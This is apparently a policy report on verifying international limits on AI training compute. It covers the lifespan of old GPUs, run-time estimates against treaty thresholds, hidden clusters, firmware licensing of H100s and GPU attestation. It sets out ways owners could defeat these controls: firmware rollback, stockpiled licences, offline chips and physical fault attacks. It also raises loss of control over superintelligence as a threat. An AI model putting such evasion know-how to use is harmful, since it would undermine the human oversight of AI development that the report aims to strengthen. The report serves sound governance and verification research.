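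Epoch AI, which compared the two machines, treats both figures as lower bounds on how long a data-centre GPU lasts, because not every failure is permanent. The Titan data come from much older hardware. The Llama data cover fairly new chips for less than two months, so they cannot show whether failures become more common with age. The oldest H100s turned four in 2026, so nobody yet knows how reliable a large fleet of them will be after eight years.

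Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about 9% would have failed by the age of three, half by five and nearly all by eight. When it tried averages of three and nine years, Nvidia's total capacity still grew 2.3-fold a year. Lifespan barely affects the old chips' share because capacity grows so fast that they soon make up a small fraction of the total, whether or not they still work. If production halted, however, whether chips lasted three or nine years on average would largely determine how long the old stock remained usable.

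More recent Epoch AI work also gives no precise lifespan. Its sales methodology gives a typical lifespan of three to six years for Nvidia chips. *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact figure as controversial and says that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

### Chips that still work but no longer pay

Much of the controversy over how long AI chips stay useful concerns accounting. A company that buys a GPU spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. A $25,000 GPU costs about $8,300 a year in the accounts if the company assumes a three-year life, but only about $4,200 if it assumes six. In 2025 and 2026, investors and technology companies argued about which assumption was realistic. Critics said that long schedules made profits look too high, because new chips would make the old ones uncompetitive well before six years. Defenders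 replied that older chips still had paying customers.

Both sides were arguing about how long a chip earns enough to justify its price. A verifier has to plan for how long the chip can work, which may be longer. For example, a company might unplug a chip after four years and write it off after six, even though it would have worked for eight.

Falling prices make old chips look like worse investments, but they don't make the chips less capable. Epoch AI assumes that a GPU loses 30% of its price each year, based on reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. The price of an H100 on a one-year rental also fell, from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

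An owner who has already bought an AI chip is better off renting it out than switching it off, as long as the rent covers the running costs. At $2 an hour, an H100 rented all year earns about $17,500. The chip uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $1,200, or 14 cents an hour. Staff, repairs and space add to that, but rents could fall a long way before an owner lost money by keeping the chip running.

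Recent demand for older chips has been strong. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for capacity. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, when Hopper was still Nvidia's leading generation. A leading AI developer was therefore willing to pay heavily for hardware up to two years old, though the price probably reflected the shortage of capacity. Whether anyone will want the same chips when they are six years old depends partly on whether that shortage lasts.

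Long contracts also keep chips in use. Most of OpenAI's rental contracts are reportedly long-term, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its existing chips as it adds newer ones.

The stronger commercial reason to remove a working chip is that it uses electricity that could run a better one. According to Epoch AI's figures, a B200 uses three times as much power as an A100 but does eight times as much computing. A data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection could therefore get about 2.7 times as much computing from the same chip power by replacing its A100s with B200s. Replacing H100s would give only about 1.5 times as much, so H100s and other Hopper chips are likely to stay installed for longer.

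A company that replaces working chips has little reason to destroy them, because it can sell them to a smaller cloud company, a university or a dealer. Epoch AI calculates that if GPUs typically spend three years in their first data centre, second-hand chips should make up less than a twelfth of total Nvidia chip capacity at any time. This calculation uses the same share formula, with capacity growing 2.3-fold a year for three years, so the limit would be much higher if growth slowed.

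Resale could make the legacy stock harder to monitor even as it shrinks. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a verifier could deal with them directly. Once they start selling their Hopper chips, the same hardware may pass to hundreds of buyers, some in other countries. The chips will also be cheap, since a $25,000 GPU that loses 30% of its value each year would sell for about $4,200 after five years. Epoch AI finds it harder to track clusters that go offline than new ones. A verifier would have the same difficulty, and could not safely stop counting a chip just because it had disappeared from its first owner's data centre.

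## Could the remaining old chips still be enough to break an agreement?

Old chips keep their computing power even when newer ones outnumber them. Three years after a changeover, they might supply only 6% of the world's computing power, but that 6% could easily be 20 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be one two-thousandth of that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore reject the idea that a regime can ignore existing chips and wait for new ones to vastly outnumber them. In their view, the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total.

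### How long a forbidden training run would take

Treaty proposals usually limit the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is the limit divided by the number of operations it performs each second.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Clusters don't reach their peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, but a well-run one might reach 40% of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and complete 10^25 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would complete 10^27 in about 290 days.

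Training DeepSeek V3 took 56 days on 2,048 H800s, which the same calculation puts at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues quote that figure for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limits. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every kind of mental work. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025) would require a licence above 10^25 and prohibit runs above 10^27.

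| Prohibited above | Proposal | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A thousand old chips could therefore break the strictest of these treaties in a month. Breaking the loosest would take 100,000 H100s most of a year, which would be much harder to do in secret. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster that size would have about 30 GPU-related failures a day, or nearly 9,000 over the run.

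Some proposals also limit the size of a cluster, which gives a verifier more time. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would take eight years to perform 10^27 operations. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, or two years if they used faster 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed. But a limit on cluster size only works if owners obey it or someone finds the clusters that exceed it.

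A government that left the agreement openly would not need to hide anything. A million H100-equivalents, fewer than Google or Meta already owns, could perform 10^27 operations in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their plan. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. They would rely instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement.

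### Better algorithms make an old cluster more useful

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each level of capability takes less computing power to reach over time. The table leaves this out and treats 10^25 operations as always producing the same model. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing power required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same cluster can effectively do 27 times as much after three years. A one-month run on 10,000 H100s would then produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^26 operations to train with today's methods, and 370 H100s could do what 10,000 do now.

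Chips wear out more slowly than algorithms improve. On Epoch AI's assumptions, half of a group of GPUs would have failed after five years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, each working GPU could do 243 times as much by then, so the group as a whole could do about 120 times as much as when it was new.

The threefold figure is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a central figure equivalent to about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two- and fiftyfold. The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine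 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. The paper tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

One reason for the spread is poor data. Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. Better training data also accounts for some of the gain. Epoch AI gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Someone with old chips could benefit from distillation too, but mainly to catch up with existing models, because it would not take them past the best model available to learn from.

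A cluster of fixed size may also gain less from better algorithms than these headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the results show that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger runs, and a cluster that stays the same size would miss that part.

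Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that for a run fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year) instead of every eight. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. But nobody has repeated these experiments at anything close to 10^25 operations, which is ten million times larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks directly at how much models improved for a given training budget. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year on the paper's own capability scale, but individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

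The table below shows what the different rates would mean for a 10^27 limit. With today's methods, a violator would need about 79,000 H100s to reach it within a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Gain after three years | H100s then needed for an equivalent one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Forethought, for a small fixed budget | 7-fold | 12,000 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's combined estimate | 16-fold | 5,000 |
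| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 27-fold | 2,900 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,000-fold | 80 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's estimate | 216,000-fold | Fewer than one |

The last row is hard to believe, probably because a rate measured over a short period cannot continue for three years. But even the slowest rate makes a large difference. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

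Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the limit regularly, lowering it whenever a model reached the same performance with less computing power. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a limit of 10^25 would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. The rule would then cover the right models again, but the verifier would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. They dislike the idea but think that without it, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. An effective research ban would greatly reduce the threat from old chips, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of the treaty to enforce.

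### Can the leaders defend themselves?

Aarne and Petrie's case for governing only the moving frontier can survive better algorithms, because these usually help large training runs as well as small ones. Leading developers could, for example, use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. By the time someone with old chips can train a model as capable as today's best, such a model may no longer be very dangerous.

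The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues for three years and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest run would use about 3,400 times as much effective compute as today's. A fixed cluster would gain only from the better algorithms, which would make its effective compute 27 times what it is now, so the largest run's lead over it would grow 125-fold. Aarne and Petrie think this growing lead matters more than the old cluster's gain in capability.

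That is reasonable if the agreement lets AI development continue under supervision. For example, if states agree only to test the most powerful models before release, a secret model trained on old H100s would be well behind the tested ones and would give its owner little military or commercial advantage.

Aarne and Petrie's argument fails if the agreement sets a fixed ceiling on capability, because the states that obey it deliberately give up the lead the argument relies on. States that kept to a limit of 10^24 operations could not train the stronger models that were supposed to protect them. A violator with 10,000 old H100s could pass the limit in three days and overtake the states that obeyed it within weeks or months.

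This argument is also weak for any danger where attack is much easier than defence. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. They add that even if defenders could eventually secure every important computer system, attackers might get capable models first. In these cases, the verifier cares whether anyone has reached a certain level of capability, and somebody else's better model may not help. The same applies if the main fear is losing control of a powerful AI system. Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

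Aarne and Petrie allow for some of this. They expect states to keep renegotiating which chips and clusters count, and to tighten the limits on unmonitored ones if those prove more dangerous than expected. They also admit that even small amounts of computing power might pose a serious threat, in which case the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI.

### Running models that already exist

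Old chips can be dangerous even if nobody uses them to train a model, because they can run models that already exist. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy the model and run it, and no later agreement can recall the copies.

Running a model (inference) takes far less computing power than training it. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A server with eight H100s, working at a tenth of its peak speed, could produce about 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 copies of the model each producing 50 tokens a second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies.

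Adapting an existing model also takes less computation than training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this further training, which 100 H100s could reach in 29 days.

The computing power needed to run a model at a given level of ability is also falling. Tadepalli's preferred estimate is that the amount needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting better hardware. This estimate is based on the prices of a small number of open models over a short period. Owners of old chips can also get better answers from the same model by using more computation on each problem.

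Aarne and Petrie consider small amounts of unmonitored computing power a limited threat as long as the weights of powerful models stay secure. Securing weights protects against models that are still secret, but not against those already published. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. After that point, a regime would also have to control inference, which would take much more intrusive measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a laptop can already run some small models. If such a model were dangerous, people could run it on laptops as well as on old data-centre chips.

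### Would anyone find the remaining clusters?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored facilities obey the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They expect the monitoring of known facilities and the tracking of new chips to remain workable as training limits fall. In the worst case, the authorities could cut a facility's power or stop chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about known facilities does not extend to old chips without built-in security, and they leave open whether monitoring from outside the chip could cover every case.

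Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They conclude that sites nobody is deliberately hiding are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts. Below that size, detection becomes much less reliable, and the number of places to check rises quickly, from between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts to between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They say that even deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

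Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-research analysis, in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish where detection stops working. They say the result shows that sites above 10 megawatts can be detected, but not that smaller ones are safe from discovery. More effort might find the smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public researchers don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is less optimistic and says a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. It also predicts that developers will get better at training one model across several sites, so a verifier could not safely ignore a site just because it was too small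 to break the limit alone.

If the 10,000 figure is roughly right, a treaty with a limit of 10^24 would be vulnerable from the start, because 1,000 H100s could break it in a month. A limit of 10^27 would initially be much harder to break, because reaching it within a year takes 79,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. But after a little less than two years of threefold yearly progress, 10,000 H100s could train an equivalent model in a year. Getting to that point would take just over three years at Forethought's slower rate and about 11 months at Epoch AI's best guess.

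Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the tracking of new chips works, verifiers need to search for hidden ones only when a country joins the agreement, because the hidden stock could not grow after that. The stock would not grow, but a search that was thorough enough when the country joined might not be thorough enough later. A verifier could reasonably ignore a cluster of 3,000 old H100s in the first year of a 10^27 limit but have to search for it in the fourth.

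## What can a firmware update add to a chip already in use?

Offline licensing makes a chip stop working when its permit runs out. If old chips had it, a verifier would have fewer hidden clusters to worry about. A firmware update might be enough to add it to chips already in data centres. Nvidia could write a single update for all H100s, whereas inspectors would have to visit every chip to seal them.

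CNAS and the American research organisation RAND outlined offline licensing in January 2024. Later that year, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version he thought a chip maker could deliver within a year. He designed it for US export controls, so a regulator issues the permits, but a treaty's verifier could issue them instead.

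### How a licence would work

Each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's digital signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip, lists speeds from 1.08 to 1.785 billion cycles a second. At those speeds, the licence would last between 6.5 and 11 days of continuous use.

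After secure boot, the licensing firmware would work as follows:

1. It looks in the chip's memory for a licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and the chip does no computing.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before. It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key.
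3. It records the licence number in secure memory, so that the owner cannot use the same licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The chip then runs normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts until the firmware finds another valid licence.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner could not replace it without invalidating Nvidia's signature. Petrie also suggests that the firmware could require signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three, in case somebody steals one regulator's key.

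Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he wanted only to switch chips on or off. The count still limits how much an owner can compute. Slowing the clock makes a licence last longer but doesn't increase how much computation it allows. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would use up about 45,000 of the example licences. An owner who had received only 5,000 could not have completed it on licensed chips. But the regulator could not tell from the count what type of work the chips were doing, because a weather simulation also uses up cycles.

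Licensing firmware may be able to measure a chip's use in more detail. According to Ansari, RAND found that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips, which a licensing scheme could adapt. However, Nvidia switches off such counters when a GPU runs in its full confidential-computing mode, because they could reveal something about the customer's work. Licensing firmware would have to read the counters without exposing them to anyone else.

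The regulator could also attach conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests renewing licences only for chips that report their location or activity. Petrie and Aarne would let renewal depend on auditors having seen evidence that the owner's recent work followed the rules. The licence gives an owner a reason to keep supplying evidence, but the evidence has to come from another source.

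Baker and colleagues note that licensing could let the verifier monitor chip use without being able to block it, for example by granting every request automatically and counting the requests. A state might accept that more readily, but it would reveal only how much the chips were running.

### Does the H100 have the right features?

Licensing firmware is useless if the owner can replace it or restore an earlier version. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL describes a separate security chip, called the CEC, that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start. The brief lists secure boot, rollback protection, remote attestation and key revocation, which lets Nvidia stop chips from accepting firmware signed with a particular key. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has all the most important features his design needs, including some secure memory, since rollback protection has to store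 the oldest permitted version number.

This inference is uncertain because it rests on a short passage in a product brief that covers only the plug-in card, not the GPU modules in a typical eight-GPU server, but other Nvidia documents support it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that GPUs of both generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that hardware prevents anyone from changing it until the next reset. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that Hopper server boards using confidential computing with firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. "Do not support" could mean only that Nvidia advises against it. If the hardware blocks the older versions, Nvidia has already shown that it can lock out old firmware on server boards, which matter most for verification.

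Some older chips have only part of this protection. During a shortage of CEC chips, Nvidia began selling the A100 80GB plug-in card and five other Ampere products both with and without one. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* says that the versions without a CEC keep secure boot and rollback protection but lack firmware attestation and key revocation. Licensing firmware could in principle run on these cards, but a remote regulator could not get signed proof that it was running. Only the part number distinguishes an A100 that supports attestation from one of the same model that does not.

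| Feature | Purpose | H100 | A100 card without a CEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and rollback protection | Keep out altered or older firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Secure memory for used licences | Stop an owner from reusing a licence | Some exists, but the free space is unknown | Some exists, but the free space is unknown |
| Attestation | Prove that the update is in place and the licences are used up | Yes for firmware; licence use would be an addition | No |
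| Several usage meters | Reveal tampering through inconsistent readings | Performance counters and probably several clocks | Probably several clocks |

### The shortage of secure memory

Petrie could not establish how much secure memory the H100 has to spare. Ordinary flash memory would not work, because an owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then restore the copy so that the licence looked unused. He instead proposes eFuses, tiny fuses inside the chip that firmware can permanently blow, so a count stored in them can only go up. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused eFuses.

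If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip would need about 280 fuses to run for five years on the example licence. With 100 free fuses, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover the same period, and with ten it would have to last about six months.

Long licences weaken the regulator's control in an emergency. Suppose the regulator stopped issuing licences just after the owner of 10,000 H100s had started new ones. If those licences lasted 18 days, the cluster could still perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the strictest proposed treaty limit of 10^24. If they lasted six months, it could perform about 6 × 10^25.

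They would also inconvenience honest owners. In the basic design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it is powered off, so a power cut could waste months of permitted use and force the chip to blow another of its few fuses.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At start-up, the chip would generate a request containing a fresh random number, the owner would pass it to the regulator, and the regulator would sign a licence valid only for that request. An old licence would not match the new number, so the chip would need no permanent record. This system would be more complicated, and every restart would depend on a reply from the regulator. A data centre without an internet connection would need another way to carry the messages in and out.

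Nvidia's public documents also do not specify which part of the GPU would do the metering and halting. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, one of which can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. These processors look suitable for licensing, but only Nvidia has the design details to confirm it. Petrie leaves the method of halting to whoever builds the system. He warns that an attacker might disable the halt or use the chip in a way that avoids the usage check, and suggests tying the check to an operation the chip must perform often.

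### How long would it take?

In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept for licensing firmware would take three months and a more robust version six, and that it could be deployed to new and existing chips within a year. He thought the work would probably be simpler than developing the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computing from another. He also said the time was hard to estimate without knowing more about the chips.

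These are one outside author's best-case figures. They cover writing and distributing the firmware, but not passing a law, setting up a regulator or negotiating with other countries. Ansari cites a much longer estimate for complete on-chip metering, in which the leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop it and widespread deployment would take another four years. Complete metering is more ambitious than a simple count of clock cycles, which explains at least part of the difference.

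Speed also conflicts with security. Petrie wants auditors and researchers independent of the chip makers to attack the design before anyone relies on it, and suggests paying outsiders who find and privately report flaws. Six months is a short time for that work. A chip maker would also have its own priorities, such as keeping costs down and not interrupting customers' work.

In April 2025, a year after Petrie's proposal, he and Aarne still wrote only that such firmware "may be possible". But they found a commercial precedent for some of the functions in Intel's Management Engine, a small controller that is built into many Intel processors and supports anti-theft features and the licensing of extra capabilities. A chip maker can therefore put such controls in ordinary products, though Intel's example doesn't show that they would hold against a state that wanted to remove them.

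### Why would an owner install it?

Owners have little reason to voluntarily install an update whose main effect is to let somebody else switch off their chips. The simplest remedy is a law requiring the update. A US law could cover a large share of the chips already in use, although Petrie is unsure whether a government could compel updates to chips it had already allowed companies to sell.

If no law required the update, he would make it a condition of buying more chips. Some foreign buyers have a "presumption of approval", meaning US export authorities normally grant their applications, and they could lose this status if they did not update. Nvidia could also make the update a condition of its warranty. It has already said it will make foreign AI cloud companies use its location software.

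Nvidia might accept licensing in order to sell chips to customers that export controls currently exclude. The US government might allow those sales if it trusted licences to prevent misuse. But those customers might not want chips that an American regulator could switch off.

These incentives would be strongest soon after a sale. A warranty eventually runs out, and a company that bought its chips from a dealer may never have had one. The threat to withhold new chips works only on a company that wants more of them. Old chips matter most if the agreement has stopped chip production altogether, and in that case the threat would not work on anyone.

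Rollback protection makes the firmware update permanent, so a Hopper GPU that Microsoft had updated would still need licences after a dealer sold it abroad. This is a good argument for installing the firmware while the large cloud companies still have the chips. But owners have a reason to hesitate, because they could not undo the update if the regulator later became hostile or stopped operating.

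The regulator would also need proof of installation. Installing the new firmware does not by itself prevent a return to the old version, so the owner must also raise the minimum version number stored in the chip. An owner who skipped this step could install the update, send the regulator a satisfactory report, and then restore the old firmware. Petrie would have each chip sign a report of its minimum version number, and says that Nvidia might need to add this number to its current attestation reports.

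Owners could cheat more slowly by stockpiling unused licences, then keep running their chips after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes requiring attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before it receives new ones. This needs a further addition to the report, and cards without attestation could not comply.

### The owner who never updates

Once the licensing firmware is installed, a chip halts when its allowance runs out, even if it is disconnected from the internet. Petrie suggests that an honest owner of an offline data centre could still obtain licences by sending the regulator a list of its chips' identities, over email if necessary, and copying the licences onto its machines.

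An owner who never installs the new firmware can keep using the chip indefinitely. Nvidia signed the old version, so the chip still accepts it. Neither Nvidia nor a regulator can update a chip that its owner keeps offline. The owner gives up later fixes and improvements, but that may matter little to someone who wants to run the same software on the same cluster for years.

The chip owners a verifier most wants to reach are also the least likely to install the update. Smugglers' customers have no warranty or approved status to lose. A state planning to break an agreement could set aside some of its chips before the deadline without updating them.

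Licensing could help a verifier estimate how many chips remained outside the system. Petrie's scheme assumes that the maker keeps a record of each chip's public key. A regulator could compare these records with the attestation reports to see which chips had never sent one. Most of these chips would probably be broken or scrapped, which would make the list hard to use. Nvidia has sold at least 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, and on Epoch AI's assumptions, about 9% of GPUs fail within three years. Even with perfect compliance, some 360,000 Hoppers would then be missing from the reports, and 10,000 hidden ones would not stand out. The regulator could use the list to find violators only if owners handed in their failed chips, or at least showed them to an inspector.

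For chips that did update, Petrie proposes unannounced inspections. If an inspector found some missing, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them, and they would stop working within days or weeks. Current export controls offer no similar remedy for stolen or smuggled chips.

### How hard would it be to break?

An owner with physical access can attack the hardware as well as the code. They might interfere with the chip during its start-up check, alter the signals the meter relies on, or tamper with the memory that records used licences. Petrie's design compares several meters and cancels the remaining allowance if they disagree, which makes interference harder but doesn't rule it out. According to an NVIDIA article on the H100's security, the Turing and Ampere generations introduced countermeasures against deliberately induced faults. But Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential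 computing on Hopper and Blackwell isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current or next-generation AI chips will be robust. They criticise the industry for not having leading outside experts attack its designs, and point out that a hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, so millions of expensive chips might have to be replaced.

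Petrie argues that an attacker would have to repeat a physical attack on thousands of chips, with costly equipment and some risk of destroying each one. How much protection this gives depends on the limit the agreement sets. If, for illustration, a technician could unlock two chips a day, ten technicians would need ten weeks to unlock 1,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a month. They would need about 20 years to unlock the 100,000 required for 10^27 operations in most of a year. The difficulty of the attack could therefore protect a limit of 10^27 operations quite well, but would hardly protect a limit of 10^24. A state might also assign far more people. Petrie and Aarne imagine one using thousands of technical experts after openly abandoning a treaty.

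A flaw in the licensing code would be worse, because the same attack would work on every chip running that version. Nvidia could sign a corrected version, but the owner would have to install it, and an owner whose chip already runs without licences would have no reason to. The firmware would therefore have to be close to right the first time, which is the main reason to doubt the six-month schedule for any purpose more serious than deterring smugglers.

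Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly describe firmware licensing as relatively quick to implement but possibly open to tampering by well-resourced actors. The protection may well be enough against a company that could lose its warranty, its suppliers and its reputation. But a verifier dealing with a state that is prepared to damage some of its chips would also want inspections or evidence from outside the chip.

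### Off-switches in new chips

Petrie moved to a hardware design in 2025. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that firmware licensing could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks because it has single points of failure. An attacker who defeats either the start-up check or the meter defeats the whole scheme on that chip.

Each of the thousands of security blocks in the newer design performs a small but necessary operation, such as directing data to the right part of the chip, and stops when its own allowance runs out. To get another allowance, the block produces a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks store only the authoriser's public key, so the chip contains no secret worth extracting.

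The extra circuitry would be small. Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 0.5% as many transistors as the 80 billion in an H100. The goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks its chips openly.

In 2024, Petrie hoped that firmware and hardware could use identical licences, so that moving from one to the other would be easy. The 2025 design makes that harder because each block needs a separate reply to its own random number. The chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of these numbers at a time, which could worry the operator of an isolated data centre who wants no unexplained data to leave. An early firmware scheme would still be useful, because its laws and licensing authority could carry over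 to the hardware version.

Both designs rely on permits that expire because, as Petrie writes in the 2025 paper, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location. A chip with embedded blocks would stop by itself when its permit expired, while an H100 without the licensing update would keep running.

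## What can the confidential-computing features in current GPUs prove?

A licence can limit how much a chip computes, but it gives no evidence of what the chip computed. Confidential computing could supply some of that evidence, and many Hopper and Blackwell servers can already run it. Its large commercial users include Apple, which is using it to expand Private Cloud Compute, the server system behind its AI features, onto Nvidia GPUs at Google Cloud. Nvidia says such a system can check that nobody has tampered with the servers before it sends them sensitive data.

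### How a GPU proves its state

Confidential computing runs a workload inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the server's owner cannot read. The CPU creates this machine, encrypts its memory and gives it one or more GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a Hopper or Blackwell GPU needs a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV technology. An H100 in a server without such a CPU therefore cannot use confidential computing.

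According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes its fused signing key to software, firmware or the host server. In the protected mode, attestation works as follows:

1. At start-up, the GPU takes measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key, which encrypts the data passing between them.
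3. The verifier requests a signed report with a fresh random number, checks that the GPU's certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with a list of correct values. A developer outlines these checks in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum.
4. If the report passes, the GPU can run the customer's programs. The customer can also wait until this point to send the key that decrypts its model or data.

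Intel explains that Nvidia's online service compares the GPU's report with Nvidia's own "golden measurements", while a separate Intel service checks the CPU. Nvidia collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its service, which some foreign owners might not accept. Nvidia also supplies a program for checking reports locally, but the verifier still needs Nvidia's list of correct values.

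A GPU can fail a check even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the GPUs' measurements. Nvidia warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 could fail these GPUs because they did not recognise the repair. A verifier checking hundreds of thousands of chips would need to rule out such causes before accusing an owner of cheating.

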